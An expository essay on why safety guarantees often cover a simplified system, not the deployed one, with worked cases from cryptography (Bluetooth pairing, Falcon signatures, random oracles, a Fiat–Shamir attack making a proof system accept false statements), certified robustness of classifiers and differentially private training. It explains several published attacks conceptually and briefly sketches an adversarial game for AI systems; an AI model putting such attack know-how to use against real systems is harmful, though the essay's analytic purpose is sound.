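# When safety guarantees cover a simplified system rather than the one deployed

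## What a safety guarantee says, and about which system

A safety guarantee is a theorem that a system will not fail in some specified way, or will fail only with some small probability. Cryptographers have proved such theorems about encryption and signature schemes since the 1980s, and machine learning researchers now prove them about image classifiers, AI agents and training methods. Each theorem is about the proved system, which is the algorithm or protocol exactly as the theorem describes it. This often differs from the deployed system, which is the software, model weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), hardware and procedures that people actually run. A gap is any difference between the two that could make the guarantee fail.

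A guarantee has five parts:

- the system, described in full, including how it sets its parameters and which inputs it checks
- the property, meaning the bad event that the theorem excludes
- the adversary or environment, meaning what an attacker can see, do and compute, or which inputs the system will meet
- the assumptions, which the proof uses without proving them
- the bound, a number that limits how often or how badly the property can fail

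The list adapts one from cryptography. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes (2019) name four components: the protocol description, the definitions (which fix the attacker's goal, powers and probability of success), the assumptions and the proof. They add that, ideally, a further stage of interpretation should give practitioners exactly the assurance that the theorem establishes. Gaps usually go unnoticed because someone has interpreted a correct theorem carelessly.

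### How a cryptographic proof fills the parts

For an encryption scheme, cryptographers define security by a game between an attacker and a referee. The referee generates a key. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and hands them over, and the referee flips a coin, encrypts one of them and returns the result. The attacker may also ask for encryptions, and in stricter games decryptions, of other texts. Then the attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the quantity of interest is the excess over one half, the attacker's advantage:

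Adv(A) = Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1/2 ≤ ε, for every attacker A that runs in time t and makes q queries.

A security guarantee depends as much on what the game allows the attacker to do as on the size of ε. In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård describes an attacker who may submit any ciphertext to the decryption algorithm except the target. This attacker has no information about the algorithm's internal state, but a real attacker who can measure radiation from the equipment may have some. A scheme can therefore be secure against the first attacker and insecure against the second.

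Cryptographers cannot usually prove the inequality outright, because they do not know how to prove that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. Instead they prove a reduction, which is a procedure that turns any successful attacker into a solver for a problem that experts believe to be hard. In Damgård's formulation, anyone who breaks the system in time T can solve the problem in time f(T). His running example is the RSA problem, which is to find x given e, n and the remainder when xᵉ is divided by n. If the best known method takes 2⁸⁰ steps and f(T) is about T, then breaking the system also takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, unless the attacker has found a faster way to solve the RSA problem.

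Designers tend to go wrong by leaving a way around the hard problem, and the reduction rules that out for every attacker the game allows. It doesn't provide certainty, which is why Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof".

### The same parts in an alignment guarantee

An alignment guarantee is a theorem that an AI system, or a method of training one, keeps some kind of bad behaviour within a stated bound. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, carry the security game over almost unchanged, so the five parts are easy to find. Their system is a set of algorithms that learn a model from data and then compute a result from a prompt and a context (the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and the output of tools). The property is a yes-or-no function φ, which is true when the result is correct,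 useful and harmless. The adversary has limited computing time and a list of permissions, such as seeing the model, altering the training data or inserting text into the context. The attacker wins by producing a result for which φ is false, and the bound is

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins] − (1 − p) ≤ ε,

where p is the probability of a good result when nobody attacks.

Readers of such a theorem need to know p as well as ε, because ε measures only how much an attacker adds to the system's existing failure rate. If a system gives bad results on 5% of honest requests and 6% of attacked ones, its ε is just 0.01.

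The property φ is a deeper difference from encryption. In an encryption game, a program can check whether a guess matches a coin flip, but Villa and colleagues state that φ is not implementable, meaning no program can decide in general whether an answer was useful and harmless. So nobody can estimate ε just by playing the game many times and counting. A tester has to replace φ with a human or automatic judge, whose mistakes introduce another gap.

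The paper's main positive theorem concerns a design with two modules, one that proposes an answer and one that accepts or rejects it. The pair is secure for the combined property if each module is secure for its own. This is a useful result about composition, but it depends heavily on that condition, and the theorem does not establish that any actual language model meets it. Damgård warns of assumptions so close to the conclusion that the result amounts to "the system is secure under the assumption that it is secure". The two-module theorem is better than that because it breaks one hard question into two smaller ones, though both still have to be answered.

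### Why theorists change the algorithm

Theorists often prove things about a modified version of the system they started with. Sometimes the original is too complex to analyse. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts the proof that complete verification of a standard kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. In other cases, the original lacks the property they want to prove. An ordinary image classifier changes its answer under tiny, well-chosen alterations to the image, so a theorem that rules out such changes can only be true of a different algorithm.

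Damgård describes a case from cryptography in which both explanations remained possible. An attacker records all the encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into the machines one at a time, choosing each target based on what the earlier ones revealed. It seems obvious that this attacker learns only the messages sent to the machines it breaks into. The natural proof would build a simulator, a program that produces a convincing imitation of the traffic using only the information the attacker is entitled to have. But the simulator must produce ciphertexts before it has the messages, and an ordinary ciphertext decrypts to one fixed message. When the attacker later seizes the key, the ciphertext decrypts to the wrong message and the imitation fails.

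Theorists repaired the proof with a new scheme, non-committing encryption, in which the simulator can produce a fake ciphertext and later make it decrypt to whatever message the proof requires. The known versions require an exchange between sender and receiver, and fresh keys for every message. Practitioners mostly kept using ordinary encryption. It may be perfectly safe against this attacker, with only the proof technique failing, or there may be an attack that nobody has found. Damgård sees nothing wrong with the practitioners' choice as long as they understand the extra risk.

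He also defends changing a design until a proof goes through, because the added ingredient may be what stops an unknown attack. Koblitz and Menezes agree that an obstacle in a proof can point to a real weakness, but they object that changes made for the sake of the proof can open new weaknesses outside the model, especially when they complicate the protocol. Their dispute is about deploying the modified algorithm. Whichever side is right, someone who cites the theorem but deploys the original algorithm has left out the ingredient the proof depends on.

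### A worked example: randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, a method for making image classifiers provably stable, shows the problem with very little mathematics. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that later work builds on. At the time, exact verification methods could handle networks of only up to about 100,000 activations, far too small for realistic photographs. So Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about a different classifier built around the network, rather than about the network itself.

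Take any network f. To classify an image x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on the noisy copy, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The class with the most votes is the answer. Call this new classifier g. If the winning class has a vote share of at least p, then g gives the same answer for every image within distance R of x, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, taken over all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. For a sense of size, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by its whole range of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

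If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues found that, among all networks that give the class a share p at x, the one that would lose the most votes splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ). In the example, a shift of length 1.0 can lower the share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority, and at 1.16 it reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. Since this is the worst case over every possible f, the theorem needs no assumption about the inside of the network. It also assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, and in both respects it is stronger than a typical cryptographic guarantee.

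Nobody can compute the vote share of a large network exactly, so the published procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to pick a candidate class and 100,000 more to bound the share, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 got 57% of images right and was both right and certified at radius 1.0 on 37%. An engineer might be tempted to run something else because the procedure takes so much computation.

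| What runs | Network evaluations per image | Time per image in 2019 | What the theorem supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed classifier with certificate | 100,100 | 110 seconds | A class and a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance of error |
| Smoothed classifier, prediction only | 100 | 0.15 seconds | The class that g returns, or an abstention; no radius for this image |
| Bare network f | 1 | about 0.001 seconds | Nothing |

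The last row holds even though f supplied every vote, because the theorem uses only the share of votes over a distribution of noisy images, in which any single image has zero probability. f can vote "cat" on 99% of the noisy images and still call the clean image a dog, or have an adversarial example very close to it. This is a realistic worry for ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues plot a standard network whose decision on a small test image flips at a distance of about 0.07.

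Running g with fewer votes saves compute and keeps the guarantee, but it shrinks the certified radius. If all of 100 noisy copies agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the winning class's share is at least 0.933, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls to 0.75. Supporting a share of 0.99 takes nearly 700 unanimous votes. In the prediction mode, which uses less compute, an attacker can also push the vote close to an even split, making the classifier abstain at a high rate without ever giving a wrong class.

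### Where certified robustness stands in 2025–26

Randomized smoothing is still the most widely used probabilistic method of certification, according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). Earlier versions used a single noise level for all images, which forced a choice between small and large radii. The paper's method removes this limitation by picking a noise level for each image, but it needs about 60% more computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing was designed for classification and that it requires tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

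Randomized smoothing still usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations per input, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They add that certificates shrink sharply when the network has not trained on noisy images, so smoothing a ready-made model gives valid results of little use. Their method replaces most of the evaluations with an analytic approximation of the vote and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. They offer a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, but the samples now come from the approximating distribution, so anyone relying on a certificate also has to check the quality of the approximation.

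A rival approach certifies the network itself. If no layer can stretch distances, the whole network cannot either (it is "1-Lipschitz"), and the margin between the top two scores gives a certified radius in one evaluation, without sampling. The proof then covers the deployed network, at least on paper. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its largest model classified 41.0% of images correctly, and 22.4% were both correct and certified at radius 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' corresponding figures in 2019 were 57% and 37%, so certifying the network itself still means considerably lower accuracy. The method also excludes attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, because attention can stretch distances without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified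 at radii comparable to those of the older convolutional designs.

A certificate of either kind establishes that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every image with a vote share of 0.75. It earns a certificate everywhere and is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can earn one as well. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certified robustness, as vendors and researchers present it, may give users a false sense of security. I̶n̶

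 practice the arithmetic matters too, because the theorems are about real numbers and computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, where the theorem allows none. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) could not reproduce the attack on smoothing, but supplies a corrected procedure that would block it.

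Cryptography has a longer record of systems broken despite correct proofs, and three classic failures recur in the cases that Koblitz and Menezes collect. A proof can idealise part of the system, for example by replacing a real hash function, whose structure an attacker might exploit, with a random oracle (an imaginary, perfectly random public function). A reduction's loss, the factor by which the guarantee is weaker than the assumed hardness of the problem, can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing at the key sizes people use. And a running machine can leak secrets through a side channel, such as timing or error messages, that the attacker in the proof could not access.

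## Comparing the proved system with the deployed one

An assessment starts with a table. Write the five parts of the theorem down the left side, put the deployed system's counterpart beside each, and mark how well the two match. Some parts need several rows, since "the system" alone covers parameters, random choices, input checks and arithmetic. Four marks are enough:

- identical: both columns describe the same thing, such as the same key length
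- proved equivalent: the columns differ, but someone has proved that the difference cannot affect the property
- tested only: people have looked for a harmful difference and have not found one
- different: the columns differ and no proof shows that this is harmless, or nobody has checked

Unchecked rows count as "different" because readers can easily mistake a blank for a match. In the randomised smoothing example, the system row for the bare network is marked "different", and matches in other rows cannot make up for that.

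Filling in the table usually takes several people. The theorem's author knows the left column, including conditions that the paper leaves implicit. The engineers who maintain the code know what it actually does, and the operators know how many queries it answers and what outsiders can observe. Checking the assumptions takes a specialist who has tried to break them. The bound requires a formula from the theorem's author and numbers from the operators.

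People tend to leave out rows that look like implementation details, such as retries, the source of randomness, rounding, input checks and the total number of uses. In the Bluetooth, Falcon and private-training cases below, the row that mattered was of this kind.

### Bluetooth: a coordinate missing from the proof

Koblitz and Menezes trace a series of broken protocols to incomplete descriptions. If a protocol contains the step "Bob sends Alice a group element", someone writing a reduction can easily assume that Bob always does so. But a dishonest Bob can send something else unless Alice checks. In one example, the cryptographer Krawczyk designed a variant of a key agreement protocol and dropped a validation step that seemed unnecessary for his proof. The step was there to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it.

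In the Bluetooth example, two devices pair by agreeing on a secret key. Alice's device picks a secret number a and sends the point A = aP, where P is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Bob's device picks b and sends B = bP. Both can compute the point abP, and its x-coordinate becomes the key. To detect an intruder who swaps the points in transit, each device hashes the x-coordinates of A and B with two random numbers and displays a six-digit result. The owner confirms that the displays match.

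In 2009 Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. The proof treated the points as elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates, so its hash covered A and B as a whole. Nine years later Biham and Neumann attacked the real version, and the attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The intruder keeps each x-coordinate and changes the y-coordinate to 0, so the displays still match. Any even multiple of the altered point is the group's zero element, which many implementations represent as (0, 0). If a and b are both even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices end up with a key the intruder knows, 0.

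In a table comparing the two systems, the row for what the hash covers would have listed whole points for the proved system and only x-coordinates for the deployed one. Lindell could have filled in the first entry, and any Bluetooth engineer could have filled in the second.

### Falcon and Falcon+

Falcon is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST selected it as one of four winners from 69 submissions. Falcon follows an older framework that has a security proof, but in *A Closer Look at Falcon*, Gajland, Janneck and Kiltz (2024) found that the proof does not carry over to Falcon. They could prove security only for a slightly modified scheme, Falcon+.

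To sign a message m, the signer picks a random string r (the salt) and hashes r and m together to get a target c. The public key is a polynomial h. Using the secret key, the signer samples a random pair of short polynomials (s₁, s₂) such that

s₁ + s₂h = c (mod q),

and the verifier checks both the equation and the length of the pair. About once in 16,000 attempts the pair comes out too long and the signer has to try again. Falcon keeps the salt and samples another pair for the same target. Falcon+ draws a new salt, and therefore gets a new target. It also includes the public key in the hash, which gives a better bound when an attacker has many users to choose from.

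The proof needs the new salt because the reduction must answer the attacker's requests for signatures without the secret key. It first samples a short pair, then computes c from the equation and sets the random oracle's answer on (r, m) to c. The attacker cannot notice this as long as c looks uniformly random, which Gajland and colleagues can show when the pair is an unrestricted sample. In Falcon, though, a signature for a given target is sampled only from the pairs that pass the length test. To imitate this, the reduction would have to compute its targets from accepted pairs only, and Gajland and colleagues could not show that such targets look random. The original scheme is therefore left without a proof, even though the retry occurs only once in 16,000 attempts. In Falcon+, the reduction can leave an overlong pair attached to its own salt and move on to a new pair and salt.

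The change adds almost no computing time, since retries are rare and sampling a pair takes far longer than hashing, but it complicates signing long messages. When Gajland (2024), in *Falcon Security Proof and Recommendations*, proposed both changes on NIST's mailing list, Falcon's co-designer Thomas Pornin supported them and explained why the salt had stayed fixed. Falcon's code lets a user feed in a very long message, such as a three-hour video, piece by piece. A new salt would mean hashing the whole video again. The user can avoid this by hashing the message once beforehand and signing the short result, but then security also depends on nobody finding two messages with the same hash. Pornin considers this acceptable with modern hash functions, though it adds an assumption and therefore a row to the table.

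*A Closer Look at Falcon* (Fouque, Gajland and colleagues, 2025), a considerably changed and expanded version of the paper, gives better figures than the original. In the table below, n bits of security means the best attack should take about 2ⁿ steps. Plain unforgeability means an attacker cannot sign a new message, and strong unforgeability means the attacker also cannot produce a second signature on a message the owner has already signed.

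| Year of proof | Scheme | Signatures allowed per key | Plain unforgeability | Strong unforgeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Falcon+-512 | 2⁶⁴ | 100 bits | 75 bits |
| 2024 | Falcon+-512 | 2⁵⁷ | 118 bits | 93 bits |
| 2024 | Falcon+-1024 | 2⁶⁴ | 256 bits | 0 bits |
| 2025 | Falcon+-512 | 2⁶⁴ | 113 bits | 113 bits |
| 2025 | Falcon+-512 | 2⁵⁸ | 119 bits | 119 bits |
| 2025 | Falcon+-1024 | 2⁶⁴ | 256 bits | 256 bits |

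The smaller scheme falls slightly short of its 120-bit target, and the larger scheme meets its target. But the 2024 and 2025 figures rest on different assumptions. The 2024 reduction has to guess which of the attacker's 2⁹⁶ hash queries will lead to the forgery. Guessing would lower the proved security by 96 bits, but the paper leaves this loss out of its figures, as is common practice. The 2025 version avoids the guess by assuming that the problem is as hard for an attacker who can choose among a great many targets as the standard lattice problem. In slides from the same month, Fouque and colleagues note that better attacks on the many-target problem might exist.

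The remaining 7-bit shortfall arises because the proof twice replaces one probability distribution with a very similar one, losing 3.5 bits each time. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Falcon-type Signatures*, use a sharper analysis that removes this loss for plain unforgeability at both sizes. All of these results are about Falcon+ and don't cover the original Falcon.

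### The filled table for Falcon

The following table compares the 2025 theorem with the original Falcon-512, running in the double-precision arithmetic that ordinary processors provide.

| Part of the guarantee | Theorem about Falcon+-512 | Deployed Falcon-512 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: retries | New salt for each attempt | Same salt for every attempt | Different |
| System: hash input | Public key, salt and message | Salt and message | Different |
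| System: arithmetic | Sampler within stated error bounds | Double-precision rounding | Different |
| Property | No forged signatures | No forged signatures | Identical |
| Adversary | Sees the public key and up to 2⁶⁴ signatures | May also measure timing or power use | Different |
| Assumption: hash | Random oracle | The public function SHAKE256 | Tested only |
| Assumption: hard problem | Many-target lattice problem is hard | Same problem, same key size | Identical |
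| Bound | 113 bits | 120 bits claimed | Different |

"Identical" in the row for the hard problem means only that the deployed keys pose the problem named in the theorem, and that problem could still turn out to be easy.

The marks for retries and hash input should soon improve. Fouque and colleagues report that the latest Falcon implementation contains both changes and that the forthcoming standard, FIPS 206, will too. At a NIST conference in September 2025, Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* gave a provisional list of changes that included hashing the public key but not the new salt. The final text will determine whether both are included, but NIST had not published even a first public draft as of August 2026, according to wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*. That announcement also introduced wolfSSL's own Falcon code, so people can deploy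 the scheme before its definition is final. Any such table should therefore name the exact software version in the right-hand column.

The arithmetic row is harder to settle. Fouque and colleagues argue that the 53 bits of double precision are enough under their measure of closeness. *TWFalcon* (Halmans, van Vredendaal and colleagues, 2025) states that Falcon in double precision does not satisfy the formally proven error bounds for a secure sampler. I would keep the mark at "different" until someone reconciles these two statements for a particular implementation.

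Rounding matters here because rounding differences can make a device produce two different signatures for the same target. Their difference is a pair that satisfies the equation with 0 in place of c, as do the polynomials that make up the secret key. *Do Not Disturb a Sleeping Falcon*, by Lin, Tibouchi and colleagues, studies how sensitive the sampler is to such errors. According to Perlner, NIST's provisional answer is to forbid deterministic signing and to require signing code to reproduce published test results exactly. That would move the row to "tested only". *Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) describes a more thorough remedy, which replaces floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point. Prest, another of Falcon's designers, adds that attackers have already exploited timing and similar leaks from floating-point code, which is also relevant to the adversary row.

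### Private training with shuffled batches

Differentially private training limits what a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record blanked out. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Leaving it aside, an observer who sees the output can revise the odds that the record was present by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 7 when ε = 2 and about 60,000 when ε = 11.

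The usual algorithm is DP-SGD, a private version of the standard method for training neural networks. At each step it takes a batch of records, computes how each one would change the model, and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds Gaussian noise, and updates the model. Choosing batches at random strengthens the privacy guarantee, because a record can leak only in the steps that use it and an observer does not know which steps those are.

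The code often forms these batches differently from how the theorem assumes. The standard calculation assumes Poisson subsampling, in which every record joins every batch independently with a small probability q. Most practical code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into consecutive batches of equal size. With 10,000 batches and q = 1/10,000, a record joins exactly one batch under shuffling, but under Poisson subsampling it may join several and has a 37% chance of joining none.

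According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), developers shuffle the training data because it is faster and fits existing training code, but they report the privacy figure for Poisson subsampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) calls this common practice, and its authors knew of no case of DP-SGD training on massive datasets with Poisson subsampling.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the true figure for shuffled batches can be substantially higher than the reported one. The following example illustrates the scale of the difference, using a simplified version of training like the one in their analysis. Each record contributes a number between −1 and 1, and the attacker sees a noisy sum for each batch. The noise has standard deviation 0.5, training makes one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, and δ = 10⁻⁶. The target record contributes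 1, and its blank replacement contributes 0.

Take Poisson subsampling first, and suppose the attacker knows what all the other records contributed to each batch and subtracts it. Batches without the target now centre on 0, and a batch with the target centres on 1. The attacker guesses "present" if any batch exceeds 3.25. A batch with the target does so with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, since 3.25 is 4.5 standard deviations above 1. But every other batch can also exceed 3.25 by chance, with probability 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹, and 10,000 of them bring the false alarms to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. The definition then requires

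3.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≤ e^ε × 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶,

so ε is at least 1.95. The standard calculation, which covers every possible attacker, gives 1.96.

Now shuffle the data instead, and let all the other records contribute −1. Since the batches are of equal size, the attacker can add that size to each sum, and batches of ordinary records centre on 0. The target's batch centres on 2. If a blank replaces the target, it still takes up a place that would otherwise hold a −1, so its batch centres on 1 and stands out from the rest. With a threshold of 4.25, the chance of a correct detection is again 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. False alarms now come almost entirely from the blank's batch, with probability 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹, because the other 9,999 centre much further below the threshold. So

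3.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≤ e^ε × 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ + 10⁻⁶,

and ε is at least 11.0. A developer who reports 1.96 has understated ε by a factor of more than five. In this example shuffling adds essentially no privacy, since the noise alone, with no random batching, also gives about 11.0.

The example uses contrived data and little noise. *Scalable DP-SGD* notes that the known gap is large when the noise is small, and that Chua and colleagues analysed only a single pass. A real model trained on ordinary data may leak much less. But ε is by definition a worst case over all datasets, so the reported number is still wrong.

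Shuffled batches are a worse case than Falcon because a calculation shows that the stated inequality is false. Falcon's security is uncertain because the proof is missing, but nobody has published an attack that exploits its reused salt, and the original scheme may be just as secure as Falcon+. The table marks both rows "different", so it also needs a note on what people know about the consequences.

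Testing can't easily correct the privacy figure. To audit a training procedure, a tester plants a chosen record, trains with and without it, and measures how well an attacker can tell the results apart. This measurement gives a lower bound on ε, so an audit can show that a reported figure is too low but can't confirm that it is correct. In the example above, the attack succeeds about once in 300,000 training runs, so an auditor who only counted successes over a few thousand runs would probably see none.

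*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) audited a defence that lowers the leakage an auditor can detect. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the defence lowered the estimated leakage under both Poisson subsampling and shuffling. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the lower bounds on leakage ranged from 0, which means only that the audit found no leak, to 1.37 across ten ways of scoring records. Test accuracy stayed close to 71%.

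A theorem about shuffling avoids the mismatch. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling because practical implementations use it, so its row for batching reads "identical". Its main results limit how favourable the trade-off between privacy and accuracy can be, and they also hold for Poisson subsampling, up to constant factors. Switching to Poisson subsampling would make the standard privacy figure valid, but developers would still face those limits.

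## Testing the idealised parts of a proof

The Falcon table marks the hash function "tested only" because the theorem assumes a random oracle, while the deployed scheme uses SHAKE256. Proofs in cryptography and alignment theory often replace a real component with an ideal one. Cryptographers have argued for more than thirty years about when this is safe for hash functions, and much of what they learned applies to other idealisations.

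### What a random oracle adds to a proof

A random oracle is a function that everyone, including the attacker, can query but nobody can inspect. It returns fresh random bits the first time anyone queries it on a string, and the same bits each time that string is queried again. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, turned this idea into a design method. The designer defines the security goal in a world with a random oracle, devises a protocol there, proves that it meets the goal, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway stress that the last step is only a heuristic, which they trust from experience.

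One of their encryption schemes shows what the method gains. Let f be a function that anyone can compute but only the owner of the secret key can invert, as with RSA. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random r and sends two strings,

f(r) and G(r) ⊕ x,

where G is a random oracle with long outputs and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The mask G(r) hides x completely unless the attacker asks the oracle about r. But an attacker who asks about r has inverted f, and the reduction, which answers the oracle queries itself, can read r off the list. So anyone who breaks the scheme can be used to invert f.

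With a real hash function this argument no longer works. The attacker computes the hash privately, so there is no list of queries to read. The attacker might also learn something about G(r) from f(r) without finding r. A designer who accepts that risk gets a much more efficient scheme. One earlier method, whose proof needs no oracle, applies f once for every bit of the message. With a 2,048-bit RSA key, a 1,000-bit message would take 1,000 applications of f and about two million bits of ciphertext. Bellare and Rogaway's scheme takes one application and 3,048 bits.

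They add the condition that the protocol must be "independent" of the hash function, because it is easy to invent a protocol that refers to a particular hash function and fails when someone uses that function. They do not define independence formally.

Bellare and Rogaway also warned that common hash functions have structure that a random oracle lacks. Given MD5(x) and the length of x, anyone can compute the MD5 value of certain longer strings that begin with x, without knowing x. If a designer authenticates each message with a tag computed by hashing a secret key followed by the message, an attacker who sees one valid tag can produce a valid tag for a longer message. Among other remedies, they suggested using only part of the hash output.

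### A scheme that fails with every hash function

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) constructs signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure whichever real function replaces the oracle. Building the signature scheme takes three main steps.

The first step is to add a harmful rule to a secure signature scheme, using a particular hash function f. If the oracle's answer on a message m equals f(m), the signer reveals the secret key. A random oracle with 256-bit outputs agrees with f on a given message with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the rule almost never applies. When f replaces the oracle, the rule applies every time. This breaks the scheme only with f, and a designer could pick another function.

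In the second step, the message specifies the function. The signer reads m as a program, runs it with m as its input, and gives out the key if the result equals the oracle's answer on m. Nobody can write such a program for a random oracle, because a random oracle has no short description. Every real hash function has one, its code, which the attacker submits as the message.

The remaining problem is running time, because no fixed time limit covers every possible hash function. In the third step, the attacker adds a short proof that the program gives the required result. The signer checks this proof instead of running the program, which would take much longer. Canetti and colleagues add that the same technique can alter practically any cryptographic scheme so that it stays just as secure with a random oracle but has no secure implementation.

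Canetti and colleagues refuted the common belief that a proof with a random oracle rules out structural flaws and leaves only weaknesses in the particular hash function. An obvious objection to their counterexample is that nobody would deploy a signer that treats messages as programs and sometimes reveals its key. They call their schemes "unnatural" and do not suggest that any published scheme has the same flaw.

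Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result implied, so they printed three separate conclusions. Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction. Suppose a scheme has a random-oracle proof based on Diffie–Hellman, a standard hard problem used in key agreement. Someone could break every implementation of the scheme without getting any closer to solving Diffie–Hellman, so the proof guarantees less than it seems to. Goldreich accepted the model as a sanity check for rejecting bad designs, but advised leaving such proofs out of papers for the time being because readers misunderstood them.

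Halevi would much rather see standards built on schemes with random-oracle proofs than on schemes without them. Such a proof rules out every attack that would also work against a random oracle, and these are often the easiest to find. Halevi also thought that the longer these schemes survived, the less likely it became that their security was an illusion. Halevi hoped to see "less artificial" examples of failure, and a convincing one took 27 years to appear.

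### How the Fiat–Shamir transform uses a hash function

The new example came from proof systems, which let a prover convince a verifier that a program gave a stated output. Checking the proof takes far less work than rerunning the program. In many of these systems, the prover first commits to its private data, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A cheating prover can answer only a tiny fraction of the possible challenges and must commit before learning which one it will get.

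This exchange is impractical on a blockchain, where thousands of computers may need to check the same claim. Publishing the transcript of one exchange does not help, because the verifier might have told the prover the challenges in advance. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir proposed computing each challenge by hashing the prover's commitment. The prover can then write the whole transcript alone, and anyone can check the challenges by recomputing the hashes.

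A cheating prover can still try many commitments until a favourable challenge comes up. If one challenge in 2²⁵⁶ is favourable, 2⁵⁰ attempts succeed with probability only 2⁻²⁰⁶. With a random oracle, theorists can turn this estimate into a proof, provided the original protocol stays secure against a cheater who can rewind the verifier and ask for new challenges. Fenzi (2026) calls this condition state-restoration soundness in *How to prove more false statements*.

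Implementers have sometimes made the transform insecure by leaving part of the statement out of the hash. Including the missing part fixes that flaw, but the 2025 attack works even when the hash includes everything.

### How a standard proof system came to accept false statements

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a proof system based on GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR represents the program as a circuit, a series of layers that add and multiply numbers modulo a large prime q. The prover claims that circuit C produces the output y when given a public input x and a private input w.

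The prover first sends a commitment to w, which is a short string that fixes w. The verifier then picks a random number r and uses it to compress the output into a single number. If the output consists of two numbers, a and b, the compressed value is

(1 − r)a + rb.

The two parties work backwards through the circuit from there, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it. When they reach the inputs, they can check them against the commitment.

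Suppose the prover falsely claims that the output is (0, 0). The compressed value of the claim is 0, and the compressed value of the true output is also 0 for at most one choice of r. If q is about 2¹²⁸, an honest verifier will practically never pick that r. But if it does, the false claim about the output becomes a true claim about the compressed value, and the prover can complete the remaining rounds honestly.

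Under Fiat–Shamir, r is the hash of the circuit, x, y and the commitment. A cheater who computes r and then alters the circuit or the inputs to suit it will get a different r. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains the way out, which is to write a circuit that computes the challenge itself. With only two output numbers, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes a circuit that computes the commitment to w, hashes it together with the rest of the statement to get r, and outputs (r, r − 1). A circuit can't easily contain a hash of its own description, so the attacker supplies that hash as part of x.
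2. The attacker claims that the output is (0, 0). This is false for every input, because r and r − 1 cannot both be 0.
3. The attacker computes the Fiat–Shamir challenge in the normal way and gets the same r that the circuit computes.
4. The true output compresses to (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0, which matches the false claim. The attacker completes the other rounds honestly, and the verifier accepts.

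The attacker never has to change anything after computing the hash. The random-oracle proof does not cover this attack because the attack relies on a circuit that contains the hash function, and a circuit can contain SHA-256 but not a random oracle.

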